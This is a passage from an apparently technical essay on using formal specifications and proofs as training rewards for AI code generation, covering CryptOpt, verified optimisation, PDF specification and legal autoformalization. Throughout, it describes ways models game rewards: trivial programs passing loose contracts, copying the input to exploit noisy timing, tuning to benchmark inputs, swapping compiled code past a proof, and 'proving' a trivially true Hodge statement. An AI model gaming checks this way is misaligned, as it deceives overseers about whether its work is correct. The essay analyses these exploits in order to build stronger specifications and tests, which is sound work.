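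Tan argues that RLVR removes the learned reward model, but someone still has to design the reward. With formal rewards, they do this by writing specifications and choosing tasks. The choice of tasks matters because a few loosely specified ones can supply much of the early learning signal.

S and W can sometimes coincide. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that should output (x + y) mod 256. The requirement fits on one line, and there are only 65,536 pairs of inputs. But the match covers only the arithmetic. A buyer who also cares about speed or power consumption needs further requirements, each of which could leave something out.

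### Testing a specification before training on it

The easiest test is to submit trivial programs, such as one that returns 0, one that returns an empty list and one that returns its input unchanged. If the checker accepts any of them, the specification is almost certainly too loose, although a few tasks do have a trivial correct answer. This test would have caught the flaw in the cowbell contract. Rejecting them all is much weaker evidence that the specification is strict enough. For example, a sorting specification might require the right order and the same elements but ignore how many times each one appears. The checker would then reject all three trivial programs but accept one that sorts the list and deletes duplicates.

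Testers can use mutation to look for subtler gaps in a specification. They make small changes to a correct program, such as replacing < with ≤ or deleting a line. If the specification still accepts a mutant that gives a different result from the original on some input, it allows both results, and a person has to decide whether this matters.

A rejected mutant can also mislead. Dafny may reject it only because the change broke a hint the proof relied on, which makes the specification look stronger than it is. Running the mutant and checking its outputs against the postcondition avoids this, provided a computer can evaluate the postcondition. Mutation also needs a correct program to start from, and mutants stay close to that program, so small edits are unlikely to turn an ordinary database into one that recalculates its values from a seed.

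A script can check for leaked answers by listing the functions that the postcondition mentions and submitting a program that calls them. This catches the farm task, which passes other tests of strength because its contract allows exactly one result for each input. It misses a formula that the model could copy, or a condition that states the answer in another form. A language model, such as the one Tan used to score leakage, may detect these cases, and it can also find where the description and the contract disagree. But Krentsel and colleagues warn that reviewers who work from the same documents share those documents' omissions, so a requirement missing from both the description and the contract is likely to stay missing.

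| Fault in the specification | Trivial programs | Mutants of a correct program | Search for leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any non-negative result is acceptable | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| A helper function contains the answer | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Sorting ignores repeated elements | Missed | Caught if a mutant drops duplicates | Missed |
| Data need not survive a restart | Missed | Caught if a mutant skips saving to disk | Missed |

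These tests all check for specifications that accept or reveal too much. To find a specification that accepts too little, a tester can check whether it rejects any known correct answers.

People found the cowbell program and the seed database differently, by optimising against the specification and then reading the output. Liu and colleagues partly automated this. An AI auditor periodically reads the current design, looks for behaviour that passes the tests but defeats their purpose, and writes new tests to block it. In one run of 50 rounds, the auditor accounted for about 1% of the $79 total cost. It caught the array trick by scrambling the keys, which forced the agent to use real hashing and reduced the database's speed by 17%. The method works only on exploits that a model has already found, and in a training run the model may have earned reward for them by then.

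## Work that comes with a ready-made specification

Some tasks come with a strong specification, so nobody has to write one from scratch. When a programmer speeds up a program, the old version determines the right answer for every input. A compression tool has to give back the original data, and a cryptographic routine has to compute a formula from a published standard.

### An existing program as the specification

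Let f be the existing function and g its replacement. The specification is that f(x) = g(x) for every input x. This determines every output of g, so a model cannot satisfy the specification by returning 0 or an empty list unless f does too.

But equality has an extreme form of the fault in the previous section's farm-area task. The specification contains the whole answer, so a model can satisfy it by returning f unchanged. Equality therefore works as a reward only if something else forces the model to change the program. In optimisation, that is a speed measurement, and in translation, it is the requirement to use another language. Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) is harder to reward, because a proof can confirm that the behaviour is the same, but no simple measurement shows whether the code has become clearer.

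The reference program can also be newly written, since a slow, simple program is often easier to write and check than a logical description of the same behaviour. In the talk *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's chief architect describes writing three lines of code that apply a function to every item in a tree. He asked an AI model for a version that uses an explicit stack, plus a proof that the two versions are equivalent, and got 70 lines of code and proof.

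Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, tried this on 189 small Lean functions. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol produced faster versions of 156 of them, each with a proof that it equals the original. One original function found the longest increasing subsequence of a list of n items by exploring up to 2ⁿ branches. The agent's version filled in a table, which takes about n² steps, and ran more than 4,000 times faster on the test inputs. Such cases were rare, and the median speedup across all 189 functions was only 1.117 times.

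Lean lets programmers attach compiled code to a definition, so an agent could prove one function correct and have the computer run another. The team banned such substitutions and checked every proof in a fresh copy of the project before accepting a rewrite.

Equality can also be too strict. Adding decimal numbers in a different order changes the rounding slightly, so requiring identical results would rule out many useful rewrites of numerical code. The specification could instead allow a small error, but Ye and colleagues warn that this makes it partial again.

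### CryptOpt and Fiat Cryptography

Elliptic-curve cryptography, which helps secure web connections, relies on multiplying and squaring numbers modulo a large prime. Experts used to write this arithmetic by hand in assembly, a low-level language specific to each type of processor, and their mistakes sometimes had security consequences. Fiat Cryptography is a compiler that generates the code for a chosen prime, with a machine-checked proof that the code computes the right function. All major browsers use code from it. But it originally produced code in languages such as C, which ordinary compilers turned into slower assembly than the experts wrote.

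*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) closed much of this gap with a random search. It starts from a randomly chosen assembly program that should be correct. It then makes one small change at a time, either moving an operation to another point where its inputs are ready or replacing an instruction with an equivalent one. It times both versions on the actual processor and keeps the change unless the new version is slower. In the main experiments, each search tried 1,000 changes on each of 20 starting programs, then another 180,000 on the best of them.

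A separate checker then compares the winner with Fiat Cryptography's code. It steps through both programs using symbols instead of numbers, so every output becomes an algebraic expression, and simplifies the expressions with proven rules. If the outputs reduce to the same expressions, they are equal for all inputs. The team proved the checker correct in Rocq (then called Coq), so nobody has to trust the search. The theorem guarantees that the assembly program writes the right outputs, restores the registers it should and leaves all other memory alone. The theorem depends on a formal description of how the processor's instructions behave. The slowest check took about five minutes on average, and most took a few seconds or less.

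Across nine primes and ten processors, the verified code ran on average 1.74 times as fast as code compiled with GCC and 1.40 times as fast as code compiled with Clang, but for multiplication with the two largest primes it was 2–3% slower than GCC's. The gains also look smaller in a complete cryptographic operation. When the team put CryptOpt's arithmetic into two hand-optimised versions in the OpenSSL library, one became about 1% faster and the other about 1% slower. CryptOpt therefore roughly matched the experts' code, which takes a long time to write and has to be redone for each prime.

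CryptOpt doesn't train a model. One of its developers suggests in the blog series Structure and Guarantees that a language model could propose the changes, because the checker would catch its mistakes. This might require a stronger checker. The team designed the current one to accept every valid program that CryptOpt's own small changes produce, but it could reject a more inventive rewrite that was also correct.

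### Rewriting a Linux parser in Rust

An old program is an imperfect specification for its translation into another programming language. Klaus (2026), in *Hardening Linux's C Code*, describes rewriting the part of Linux that reads the format descriptions that video devices send. The C code had two serious memory errors, reported sixteen years apart, and attackers used the second to unlock phones.

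The team tested whether the two versions were equivalent but did not prove it. A fuzzer, which generates large numbers of unusual inputs, ran both versions 54,019 times without finding a difference. To verify safety, the team translated the Rust code into Lean and proved that it never has undefined behaviour and that the first pass, which counts how much space is needed, never undercounts. An undercount had caused the 2024 flaw. The team had not yet finished proving that valid input never makes the parser stop with an error.

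An early fuzzing run reported a difference because the team had compiled the C code without a setting that the kernel uses to handle numbers too large for their type. The old program's behavior depended on that compiler setting as well as on the source code.

The old program was also wrong. Both versions calculated a buffer size by multiplying three numbers from the device, and the product could overflow, making the size far too small or even zero. The fuzzer could not detect this because the versions agreed. A reward for exact equivalence would have given nothing to a model that corrected the size. Nobody wants a translation to copy the old memory errors either. The specification should therefore require the two versions to match except on certain inputs, which someone has to choose.

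Proving equivalence across languages also requires a formal model of both languages. Ye and colleagues had agents translate 40 programs from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean, and could only test whether the translations matched the originals. The translations passed 88% of the hidden tests that the originals passed, but only 63% for the archiving program 7zip. The team later proved faster Lean code equal to these translations, which doesn't show that the faster code matches the original programs.

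### Round trips

Some pairs of operations should cancel out. De Moura reports that a general-purpose AI model converted zlib, a C compression library, into Lean, passed its test suite and then proved this theorem about the result, called lean-zip:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

It holds for every compression level and all data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte). The specification is one line long, and a program that loses or alters even one byte fails it.

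But a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged also satisfies the equation, as long as the decompressor does the same. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the compressed file or the time it takes to produce, and it doesn't cover damaged files or files made by other programs. It doesn't specify the file format either, because two programs that share a private format can undo each other's work perfectly. The test suite gives some evidence about the format. Encryption shows the weakness most clearly, since a program that never scrambles the message passes the round-trip test but keeps nothing secret.

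A trainer could have a model write a compressor, require a proof that a standard decompressor, fixed in advance, recovers the original data, and reward smaller compressed files. If the model also wrote the decompressor, it could store the benchmark files inside it and "compress" each one to a number. Fixing the decompressor prevents this because the compressed file then has to contain all the information needed to rebuild the original.

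### Standards and reference models

Engineers often have a specification because products from different organisations have to work together. An instruction set such as RISC-V defines what each instruction does to a processor's registers and memory. A fast processor works on many instructions at once, and its designers can try to prove that the results always match those of a simple model that executes one at a time. Designers can reuse that model for every new processor with the same instruction set.

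Cryptographic standards are also reusable as specifications. Microsoft is verifying its cryptographic library SymCrypt in Lean, working from its engineers' Rust code. De Moura notes that the engineers keep optimising this code for new hardware, so the proofs have to be updated. The mathematical function doesn't change, so each optimisation would be a new task with the same specification.

Amazon's Cedar is a language for rules about who may do what in an application. Its developers defined the language's behaviour in Lean and proved, in 18 person-days, that its validator is sound, meaning that policies that pass validation don't cause certain kinds of error when they run. The specification took little effort because the developers had designed the language themselves. It covers how Cedar applies a rule, but not whether a company has written the right rule.

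### Equivalence as a training reward

In *LLM-VeriOpt*, Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to optimise code in the intermediate language of LLVM, a widely used compiler system. Their checker was Alive2, which turns the old and new code into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether they are equivalent. Before training, 73.2% of the model's outputs on 4,386 test functions were correct, but most of these were copies of the input, and only 16.4% of all outputs were both correct and different from the input.

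In the main correctness stage, the team rewarded equivalence and similarity to the output of LLVM's own optimisation step. A final stage rewarded speed. Let u be the old running time divided by the new one. The reward in that stage was

r = 0 if Alive2 did not confirm equivalence, or if u ≤ 1,

r = min(1, (u − 1)/(U − 1))^γ otherwise.

U is a cap, set so that only a fifth of the speedups from LLVM's own step exceeded it on the training data. γ is a number above 1 that makes large speedups count disproportionately. Speed counts only if the output is correct. A copy of the input has u = 1 and earns nothing.

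After training, 89.9% of outputs were correct and only 1.5% were copies. The code was 2.30 times as fast as unoptimised code, compared with 2.39 times for LLVM's hand-written step. The model did better than that step on 20.1% of functions and worse on 22.6%. Keeping the better version of each function gave a 17% improvement over LLVM's step alone, so the model had found optimisations missing from the step it learned from.

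This is close to a formal reward, but Alive2 gives only a solver's verdict, as Dafny does, and it checks only a limited number of loop repetitions. Fang and colleagues found that its verdict was wrong on a couple of test cases. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) describes a possible replacement, in which a language model writes Lean proofs that a compiler's changes preserve a program's meaning. Its test set contains 148 such changes.

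Other training projects reward speed but use weaker checks. *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a 7-billion-parameter model whose programs passed their tests 96.0% of the time and ran 1.47 times as fast as GCC's optimised output. Fang and colleagues point out that the model's accuracy fell to zero when GCC's output was removed from its prompt.

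Chip design has a similar gap. *ChipSeek* (2025) describes training a model to reduce a circuit's power, delay and area, but only once the circuit passes every test in simulation. *Alpha-RTL* (2026) uses weights of 0.1 for valid syntax, 1 for correct function and 10 for physical quality, and stops the evaluation when a design fails a stage. Without the early stop, these weights would let a small, fast but incorrect circuit outscore a correct one.

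Formal checks are more common where agents rewrite circuits without being trained on the result. In *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026), four agents take turns trying to cut power use by switching off the clock signal to idle parts of a chip. A rewrite must first pass a formal equivalence check. It must then use less power than the last accepted design, meet the target clock speed and take up at most 10% more area than the original. *RTLREX* (2026) describes how to reconstruct a readable design from a circuit's logic gates. If a direct comparison is inconclusive, an agent splits it into smaller proofs. In a pilot for *CktFormalizer* (2026), a language model proved in Lean that circuits met their specifications in 19 of 30 problems. A trainer could use checks like these as rewards, much as Fang and colleagues used Alive2.

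| System | Correctness check | Score | Trains a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuepper and colleagues | Verified equivalence checker | Time on the target processor | No |
| Ye and colleagues | Lean proof of equality | Time on hidden inputs | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Alive2 | Estimated time | Yes |
| *ChipSeek* | Simulation tests | Power, delay and area | Yes |
| *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* | Formal equivalence check | Power, with limits on area and timing | No |

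### What a model can still game

A proof of equality prevents a model from gaining speed by giving wrong answers. This is a large benefit, since Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU routines one optimisation system had accepted. But the proof doesn't cover the score, which a model can game in other ways.

A model can tune a program to the benchmark. For example, if the model has access to the timing inputs and they are all sorted lists, it can write a function g that is fast and correct for sorted lists. It can then write a program that checks whether a list is sorted and runs g if it is, or the old function f if it isn't. This program provably returns the same output as f on every input, but the check makes it slightly slower than f on unsorted lists. Ye and colleagues hid the timing inputs from their agents to prevent such tuning.

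Timing is also noisy. In an earlier experiment that Ye and colleagues cite, researchers timed 500 pairs of identical programs and measured an average "speedup" of 1.12, rising to 1.91 in the top 5% of cases. If a model returned the original program 16 times, the chance that at least one copy would land in that top 5% is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, and training would then reward copying. The median speedup of 1.117 on the Lean functions would be unconvincing with timing this noisy, but Ye and colleagues ran nine paired trials on a fixed processor core and alternated the order. CryptOpt's developers also interleaved repeated runs and used the median time. They sometimes got faster code by optimising on a different machine from the target, apparently because its timings were steadier.

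Estimating a program's speed avoids the noise of timing it, but the estimate depends on a model of the hardware. For their reward, Fang and colleagues added up LLVM's estimated delay for each instruction instead of timing the programs. This sum ignores how often a loop repeats an instruction and how much a processor can overlap its work. They acknowledge that this approach would fail for changes more complex than the small, local ones they trained on. Proofs could cover part of the score, for example by showing that a new algorithm needs fewer steps, but an algorithm with fewer steps can still be slower in practice.

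Finally, a model can sacrifice anything that nobody measures. In one *CktFormalizer* run that optimised for area, the chosen circuit still missed its timing target by 0.37 nanoseconds, the same amount as the starting design. In cryptography, the danger is a side channel, which lets an attacker learn a secret from something like the program's running time. A multiplication routine that skips a step whenever a bit of the secret key is 0 may be faster and always give the right answer, but its running time reveals the key.

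CryptOpt's developers argue that their search cannot introduce such leaks because it never adds branches or memory addresses that depend on secrets. The checker also rejects branches. But the main theorem covers outputs and memory, not protection against timing attacks. Processors have the same problem. The Spectre attacks, made public in 2018, extracted secrets by measuring traces of work that chips had started and then discarded, even though the chips followed their instruction sets. Someone who wants protection from side channels has to add it to the specification.

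### A small share of code that much else depends on

Programs with ready-made specifications tend to be old, stable and widely shared. Fiat Cryptography supplies only a few small routines, but browsers use them for a huge number of secure connections. Compilers process nearly all other software, and an error in a processor or a compression library can affect programs whose developers have never heard of it. Small improvements to such code, or to the numerical routines used to train AI models, can therefore be worth a lot, even though few people are paid to write either.

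In ordinary applications the gains are more modest. Ye and colleagues' agents made 92 proven rewrites in 17 translated programs. The rewritten functions ran on average 1.864 times as fast, but the applications only 1.120 times. That is roughly what one would expect if the rewritten functions had taken up 23% of the running time, since

1 / (0.77 + 0.23/1.864) ≈ 1.12.

The proven speedups made the translations faster, but the optimised programs were still about seven times slower than the originals in C, C++, Go and Rust, so they are not yet practical to use.

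Proving programs equivalent may matter more as a source of training tasks than as a share of paid work. Ye and colleagues point out that every function in an existing codebase can serve as a task, with the function itself as the specification, and that scoring speed lets a model keep improving after it has learned to write correct code. For now, their method covers only functions whose effects Lean can describe, which excludes those that read files or use a network. Much of programmers' paid work is changing what software does, and the old program cannot specify the new behaviour.

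## Why most software has no complete specification

When there is no old program or published formula to compare the software with, someone has to write the specification from scratch. Mike Dodds, who has spent years scoping verification projects for clients of the software company Galois, thinks nobody can do this for most software. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), he argues that specification is the harder problem, since proof is merely expensive.

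We know how to build a verified compiler because researchers have already built one, CompCert. Verifying GCC, a much more widely used compiler, would take a huge number of proofs, but Dodds bets that a desperate world could do it for less than about $2.4 billion. He isn't sure the same money would be enough to verify Chrome, because nobody can say precisely what a web browser is supposed to do. He expects cheap AI proofs to let people quickly verify every compiler and microkernel (the small core of some operating systems), but he expects progress to stall after that.

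### Five marks of a useful specification

Dodds lists five characteristics that the most useful specifications often share. The table applies them to his two examples.

| A useful specification is | Compiler | Web browser |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematically clean | The compiled program does only what the source program allows | Page layout, video, scripts and privacy settings share no simple notion of correctness |
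| Easy to reason about | Programmers can study the source code and ignore the machine code | A full description would be about as hard to follow as the browser |
| Encapsulated, with a clear boundary | Source code goes in and machine code comes out | Websites, extensions and the operating system all affect the result |
| Broadly agreed upon | Hardly anyone wants a compiler to change what a program does | Users, advertisers and website owners want different things |
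| Stable under change | A new optimisation leaves the requirement alone | New features keep changing the requirement |

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (programs that read structured data) and microkernels fit these criteria well, and they are also the main successes of formal verification. Dodds considers them a tiny, unrepresentative niche.

A single system often has some parts that can be completely specified and others that can't. Ambrose, Robinson and colleagues (2020) point out in *Topological Differential Testing* that a testing tool found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, and that nobody can properly verify a parser for the 2011 version of C because its written standard is ambiguous. Conversely, a browser contains parts that are easy to specify, such as the cryptographic arithmetic discussed in the previous section.

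Most systems do have informal specifications, but these cover different parts and contradict each other. Some of Dodds's clients have a two-slide presentation and others have 7,000 pages of requirements. When Galois reports that a system does something its documents rule out, the client may answer that it doesn't matter or that the team changed that six months ago.

### Several years of work on PDF

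PDF should be easy to specify because it has a maintained standard, billions of example files and about 60 viewer programs. In 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme called SafeDocs to make file formats safer, since attackers exploit places where the rules are unclear. Galois spent several years working on a formal specification of PDF with the PDF Association, the industry's main body, and built a language called DaeDaLus for the purpose.

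The PDF standard has 1,000 pages of English and more than 70 references to other documents that implementers must also follow. Galois' *Room for Disagreement* describes an ambiguity dating from 1993. A PDF can store a small image with settings such as "Width", which the file may shorten to "W". The standard did not specify which value to use if a file gave both names with different values. Galois noticed the problem only when it tried to simplify its formal definition of the format. The team made a test file with eight such images, and six prominent viewers displayed it inconsistently. The standard's working group then ruled that the abbreviation takes precedence. By June 2023, SafeDocs participants had filed 117 clarifications of this kind, of which the standards body had approved 88, according to DARPA (2023).

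Clarifying the standard helps less with files that already break it. When a PDF won't open, people blame the program, so every PDF reader tries to repair faulty files, each slightly differently. Ambrose and colleagues ran five programs on a large collection of PDFs from US government websites. A strict validator processed only 21% of the files without an error message, while the other four programs each processed 95% to 99%. Programs often open a file despite reporting an error, so these figures undercount the files they can open, but they do show how far the PDFs in use depart from the written standard.

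In a large collection, therefore, some files clearly follow the standard and some are clearly malicious, but Dodds says that most are neither. *Statistical detection of format dialects using the weighted Dowker complex* (Robinson, Li and colleagues, 2022) used about 200,000 PDFs that experts had sorted into good and bad. This need not contradict Dodds, because the experts had selected the files for a test and had made some of the bad ones themselves. They also counted a faulty file as good if there was only one way to correct it.

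A specification can describe what existing readers do or prescribe what they should do. Dodds writes that by the end of the project, Galois's specification neither matched real readers nor captured what the team thought correct behaviour should be.

Other accounts are more positive. Diatchki, Dodds and colleagues (2024), in *Daedalus*, report that testers who attacked several PDF parsers found defects in all but the one built from Galois's work. These accounts are compatible, because a parser can be safe without handling every file that people want to open. One aim of DARPA's *SafeDocs* was to find a simpler, safer subset of each format.

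Suppose a model earned a formal reward for writing a PDF reader and proving that it accepts only strictly valid files. If the strict validator's error messages are a guide, that reader would reject about four in five of the government PDFs. A looser specification would have to define how to repair each broken file, and nobody agrees on that. Software that creates PDFs is easier to reward because it can keep to the strict subset without inconveniencing anyone, though a valid file can still have the wrong contents.

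### Three obstacles

People often confuse three reasons why a specification is missing. We can tell them apart by asking the people concerned what should happen in a situation the documents don't cover.

If they all give the same answer at once, it only needs to be written down. This can still be a lot of work. Communications of the ACM's *It's the Specification, Stupid!* estimates 100 to 120 person-years for eight to ten large, reusable specifications of basic components such as databases and operating-system kernels. AI can do much of this writing, and the next section looks at how well it translates requirements. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) grades specifications written by language models against recordings of the running system. Even when a specification gets a good grade, someone still has to decide which of the system's behaviour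 is intended.

People can hold firm but conflicting views about what software should do. For example, the makers of a PDF viewer want to open broken files, while the makers of a security scanner may want to block them. Robinson and colleagues note that when a standards body tries to resolve an ambiguity, the interested parties bring their own example files, which are probably not a fair sample. AI could find such conflicts sooner and count how many existing files each proposal would affect, but someone would still have to give way, or a body that everyone accepts would have to decide.

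Sometimes people haven't decided what their software should do, so there is no settled intention to write down. Dodds describes asking clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour and hearing that they haven't thought about it. This happens in mathematics too. The Yang–Mills problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize, asks for a rigorous foundation for part of particle physics. In the online discussion *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems* (Joseph, 2025), Kevin Buzzard recalled a talk in which the speaker said the problem isn't well defined and is more a case of "we'll know a solution when we see it". Another participant thought there were several reasonable formulations, but that writing one in Lean would be enough work for a PhD.

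Dodds writes that "even Claude can't tell us what to want," but AI can help people decide by building prototypes and asking about awkward cases. If the AI picks an answer itself, the specification records the AI's choice, and proving that the program meets it doesn't show that the program does what people want.

Cheaper AI labour therefore removes much of the first obstacle but only eases the other two. It is unclear how much software each obstacle blocks, since Dodds relies on the example of PDF and his experience with clients, not on a survey. If most missing specifications could be written but haven't been, his conclusion is too pessimistic.

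### Partial specifications and new designs

Dodds's argument is about complete specifications, and he agrees that partial ones can be valuable. His example is the Rust compiler's borrow checker, which guarantees that ordinary Rust programs don't make memory errors, such as using memory they have already freed. The same requirement applies to every program, so developers don't have to write it themselves.

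Developers can also make a specification easier to write by designing a new system around it, as Amazon did with Cedar. The Communications of the ACM article recommends doing this much more widely, by checking specifications first and then generating software from them. Dodds doubts that this would usually be worth the cost. In Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, he says that many developers, even of high-assurance systems, put almost no value on having fewer bugs because they have already budgeted for bugs. Cheap AI proofs could change that, but they would not make it easier to agree on a specification.

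A specification may not be much simpler than the program either. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) calls it a misconception that specifications are simpler than code. This criticism fits applications with hundreds of unrelated features, but not sorting or compression, which have short specifications. Dodds also compares specification to programming and finds some hope in the comparison, because better tools have made programming available to hundreds of millions of people.

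The range of software that can be specified can grow. Dodds acknowledges that compilers and microkernels are natural to specify only because of techniques that took half a century to develop. Parts of a browser that now seem impossible to specify may later seem routine, and AI could speed this up by inventing better formal descriptions. But better descriptions would not settle how a file viewer should repair a broken file.

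### A good constraint can be a poor reward

A partial specification works well as a constraint when there is a separate incentive to make the program useful. A Rust developer wants a working program, and the compiler rejects programs with memory errors. But if a model is rewarded for memory safety alone, it can earn the reward with an empty program. Adding more safety properties may not help. A PDF reader that refuses every file would still meet the requirements that it never crash, never misuse memory and always finish.

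Let c(y) be the formal reward, 1 or 0, that program y earns under the partial specification, and let u(y) be a separate score for usefulness between 0 and 1, such as the share of tests passed. There are two ways to use the proof:

r₁(y) = c(y)

r₂(y) = c(y) × u(y)

Under r₁, a safe program that does nothing earns 1, the same as an excellent program. Under r₂, the do-nothing program earns 0 if it passes no tests, and an unsafe program earns 0 no matter how many tests it passes. So r₂ uses the partial specification as a constraint, which is better than using tests alone because the proof also covers untested inputs.

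But a model can still game the score u with a memory-safe program. Checking only memory safety leaves u to measure nearly everything the user cares about, whereas the compiler-optimisation reward in the previous section used the score only for speed.

### Theorem statements too long to read

Even if a complete specification exists, someone has to check that it means what people think it does. This can be a burden even in mathematics, where specifications are usually at their best. Xena describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a prize problem in geometry, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib. The extra code is needed because Mathlib doesn't yet define some of the objects in the conjecture.

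Mistakes in such definitions can be serious. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a separate collection, contained a statement of the Hodge conjecture that reviewers rejected in September 2026. Its definitions accidentally implied that the geometric objects had no points, which made the statement trivially true. Correcting this alone would have made the statement false, because another definition left a crucial map unspecified, allowing it to be zero everywhere. A model trained on the original statement could have earned a reward for "proving" the Hodge conjecture without doing any of the mathematics.

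The classification of finite simple groups is a larger example. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. By the theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to a known infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom released a machine-checked proof. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the proof has about 43.1 million lines and that Axiom's AI agents produced it in 24 days.

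The theorem statement takes only a few lines, but it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Reading them at a minute per line would take more than 90 hours. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups.

He thinks the proof by Axiom's system is the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If the library had defined the wrong group in place of a sporadic one, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But the proof doesn't rule out a list that is too broad. If one entry accidentally covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial to prove.

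Mathematicians can also test a definition by proving known facts about it. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves how many elements each has and that each is simple. Each sporadic group is the only simple group of its size, so those two facts identify it. Someone could prove the same facts about the groups in Axiom's library, replacing hours of reading with proofs that AI can write.

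Software rarely has such identifying facts. The seL4 microkernel comes with a proof that its code matches an abstract model, but Dodds admits that he hasn't read the model in detail and guesses that most seL4 users haven't either. For a cryptographic library at Amazon, Galois wrote 30 or 40 caveats explaining what its proofs covered. Dodds has seen such caveats get lost as a client's engineers explain the result to managers, who pass it to the publicity team, which may then announce that the system has no bugs.

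## Translating laws, policies and requirements into formal specifications

Statutes, tax forms, refund policies and safety standards already contain a huge number of rules. If AI could reliably translate them into a formal language, nobody would have to write formal specifications from scratch, and formal rewards could spread to much of the work the rules govern. Researchers call this translation autoformalization.

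Christian Szegedy, then at Google, made an influential case for autoformalization in a 2020 paper, *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed a system that learns to translate mathematical texts into formal statements while learning to prove them. New statements give the prover practice, and a better prover helps check new translations, so both skills can improve with little human labelling. He expected this to produce general reasoning ability in mathematics and computer science, and to help with writing software. In a 2025 episode of the TWIML AI podcast, *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, he presents formal reasoning as a route to safer AI and a source of verifiable data for training models that surpass human scientists in specialised fields.

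Carina Hong, who runs Axiom, says in Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI* that "anything that can be specified can be proven." Taken literally, this is too strong, because some specifications are impossible to meet and some true statements have no proof from a given set of axioms. It is more plausible as a forecast about ordinary programs, given how quickly vericoding has improved. But Hong adds that humans are bad at specifying everything they want. Autoformalization helps only if the translation means the same as the original. Shafto, a DARPA programme manager, puts preserving meaning first among four challenges for the field in the talk *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*.

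Translation errors are harder to detect in laws than in theorems. A mistranslated theorem is often false, so the prover's failure reveals the mistake. But a program can provably follow a mistranslated benefit rule, so verification can succeed despite the error. Szegedy's feedback loop is therefore much less effective outside mathematics.

### Lawyers and programmers writing Catala

Some tax and benefit law is an algorithm written in prose, but in an order that suits lawyers better than programmers. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) gives the example of Section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell their main home exclude some of the profit from their taxable income. One paragraph limits the exclusion to $250,000. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples, and another denies the exclusion to anyone who used it for a different sale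 in the previous two years.

Catala, a programming language for legal rules, uses default logic, in which a general rule holds unless an exception applies. Programmers can therefore place the code for each exception next to the paragraph of law it comes from. A lawyer and a programmer work through the text together, with the programmer writing the code and the lawyer checking that it matches the law. In the French agencies that the Catala team studied, lawyers instead wrote a long prose specification for programmers, who often never looked at the law itself and spent hours on the phone asking what the specification meant.

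Translating law into code is slow but manageable. Translating about 15% of Section 121, including its most used exceptions, took the team four two-hour sessions. Merigoux (2022) reports that turning 106 pages of French housing benefits law into 7,000 lines of code took 50 hours of joint programming and 120 hours of legal research and other coding.

Translating the law this carefully exposed mistakes in existing software. The team's version of French family benefits, which covers 27 articles of law, agreed with the government's online simulator on the cases they could compare. But the simulator's published source code missed an exception to the income cap for one-child families in overseas territories, which its maintainers fixed after the team reported it. For housing benefits, researchers couldn't see the official code, so they wrote their own and interviewed the officials who draft the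 rules. *Rules, Computation and Politics* describes three kinds of choice that developers make unnoticed when they translate the law: imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization".

Other problems are in the law itself. Under Section 121, a surviving spouse can still use the $500,000 limit if the sale takes place no later than two years after the death. Suppose the death was on 29 February 2024 and the sale on 1 March 2026. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024) point out in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* that Java's standard date library rounds such a deadline down to 28 February, while a common Unix tool rounds it up to 1 March. The limit is therefore $250,000 with the Java library and $500,000 with the Unix tool. The researchers also built an analyser that looks for results that depend on the direction of rounding, and it found several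 in the Catala code for housing benefits. Some laws specify a rounding convention. When a law doesn't, someone has to choose one, because a proof checker would accept either.

### Tax forms and EU law

Language models can now do much of this translation. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, with a small function for each calculated box. The system ran the code on sample returns, and a model rewrote any function that gave a wrong value. The team then tested the finished code on separate returns written by accountants. With GPT-6, the code got every return right for both 2024 and 2025.

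"Accuracy" here means that every box the test checked matched the accountant's figure, not that the code matches the form on every possible input. The 2025 test returns covered 93% of the boxes but only 73% of the branches, or alternative paths, in the code. The abstract compares the 100% with 66% for a model that filled in the returns directly, without translating the forms. This difference is hard to interpret because the published 2025 percentages are consistent with 40 test returns for the translated code but 50 for the direct attempts. GPT-6 also scored 95% for 2025 and 100% for 2024 when it translated the forms in a single pass, so the repair loop added little for that model.

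Han and colleagues used proofs as a stricter test. They picked 50 boxes at random and had Claude Code try to prove that Claude Opus 5.5's version of each was equivalent to a reference version. Claude Code proved 43 equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Opus was wrong in six of those seven. The reference was wrong in the other, where it gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

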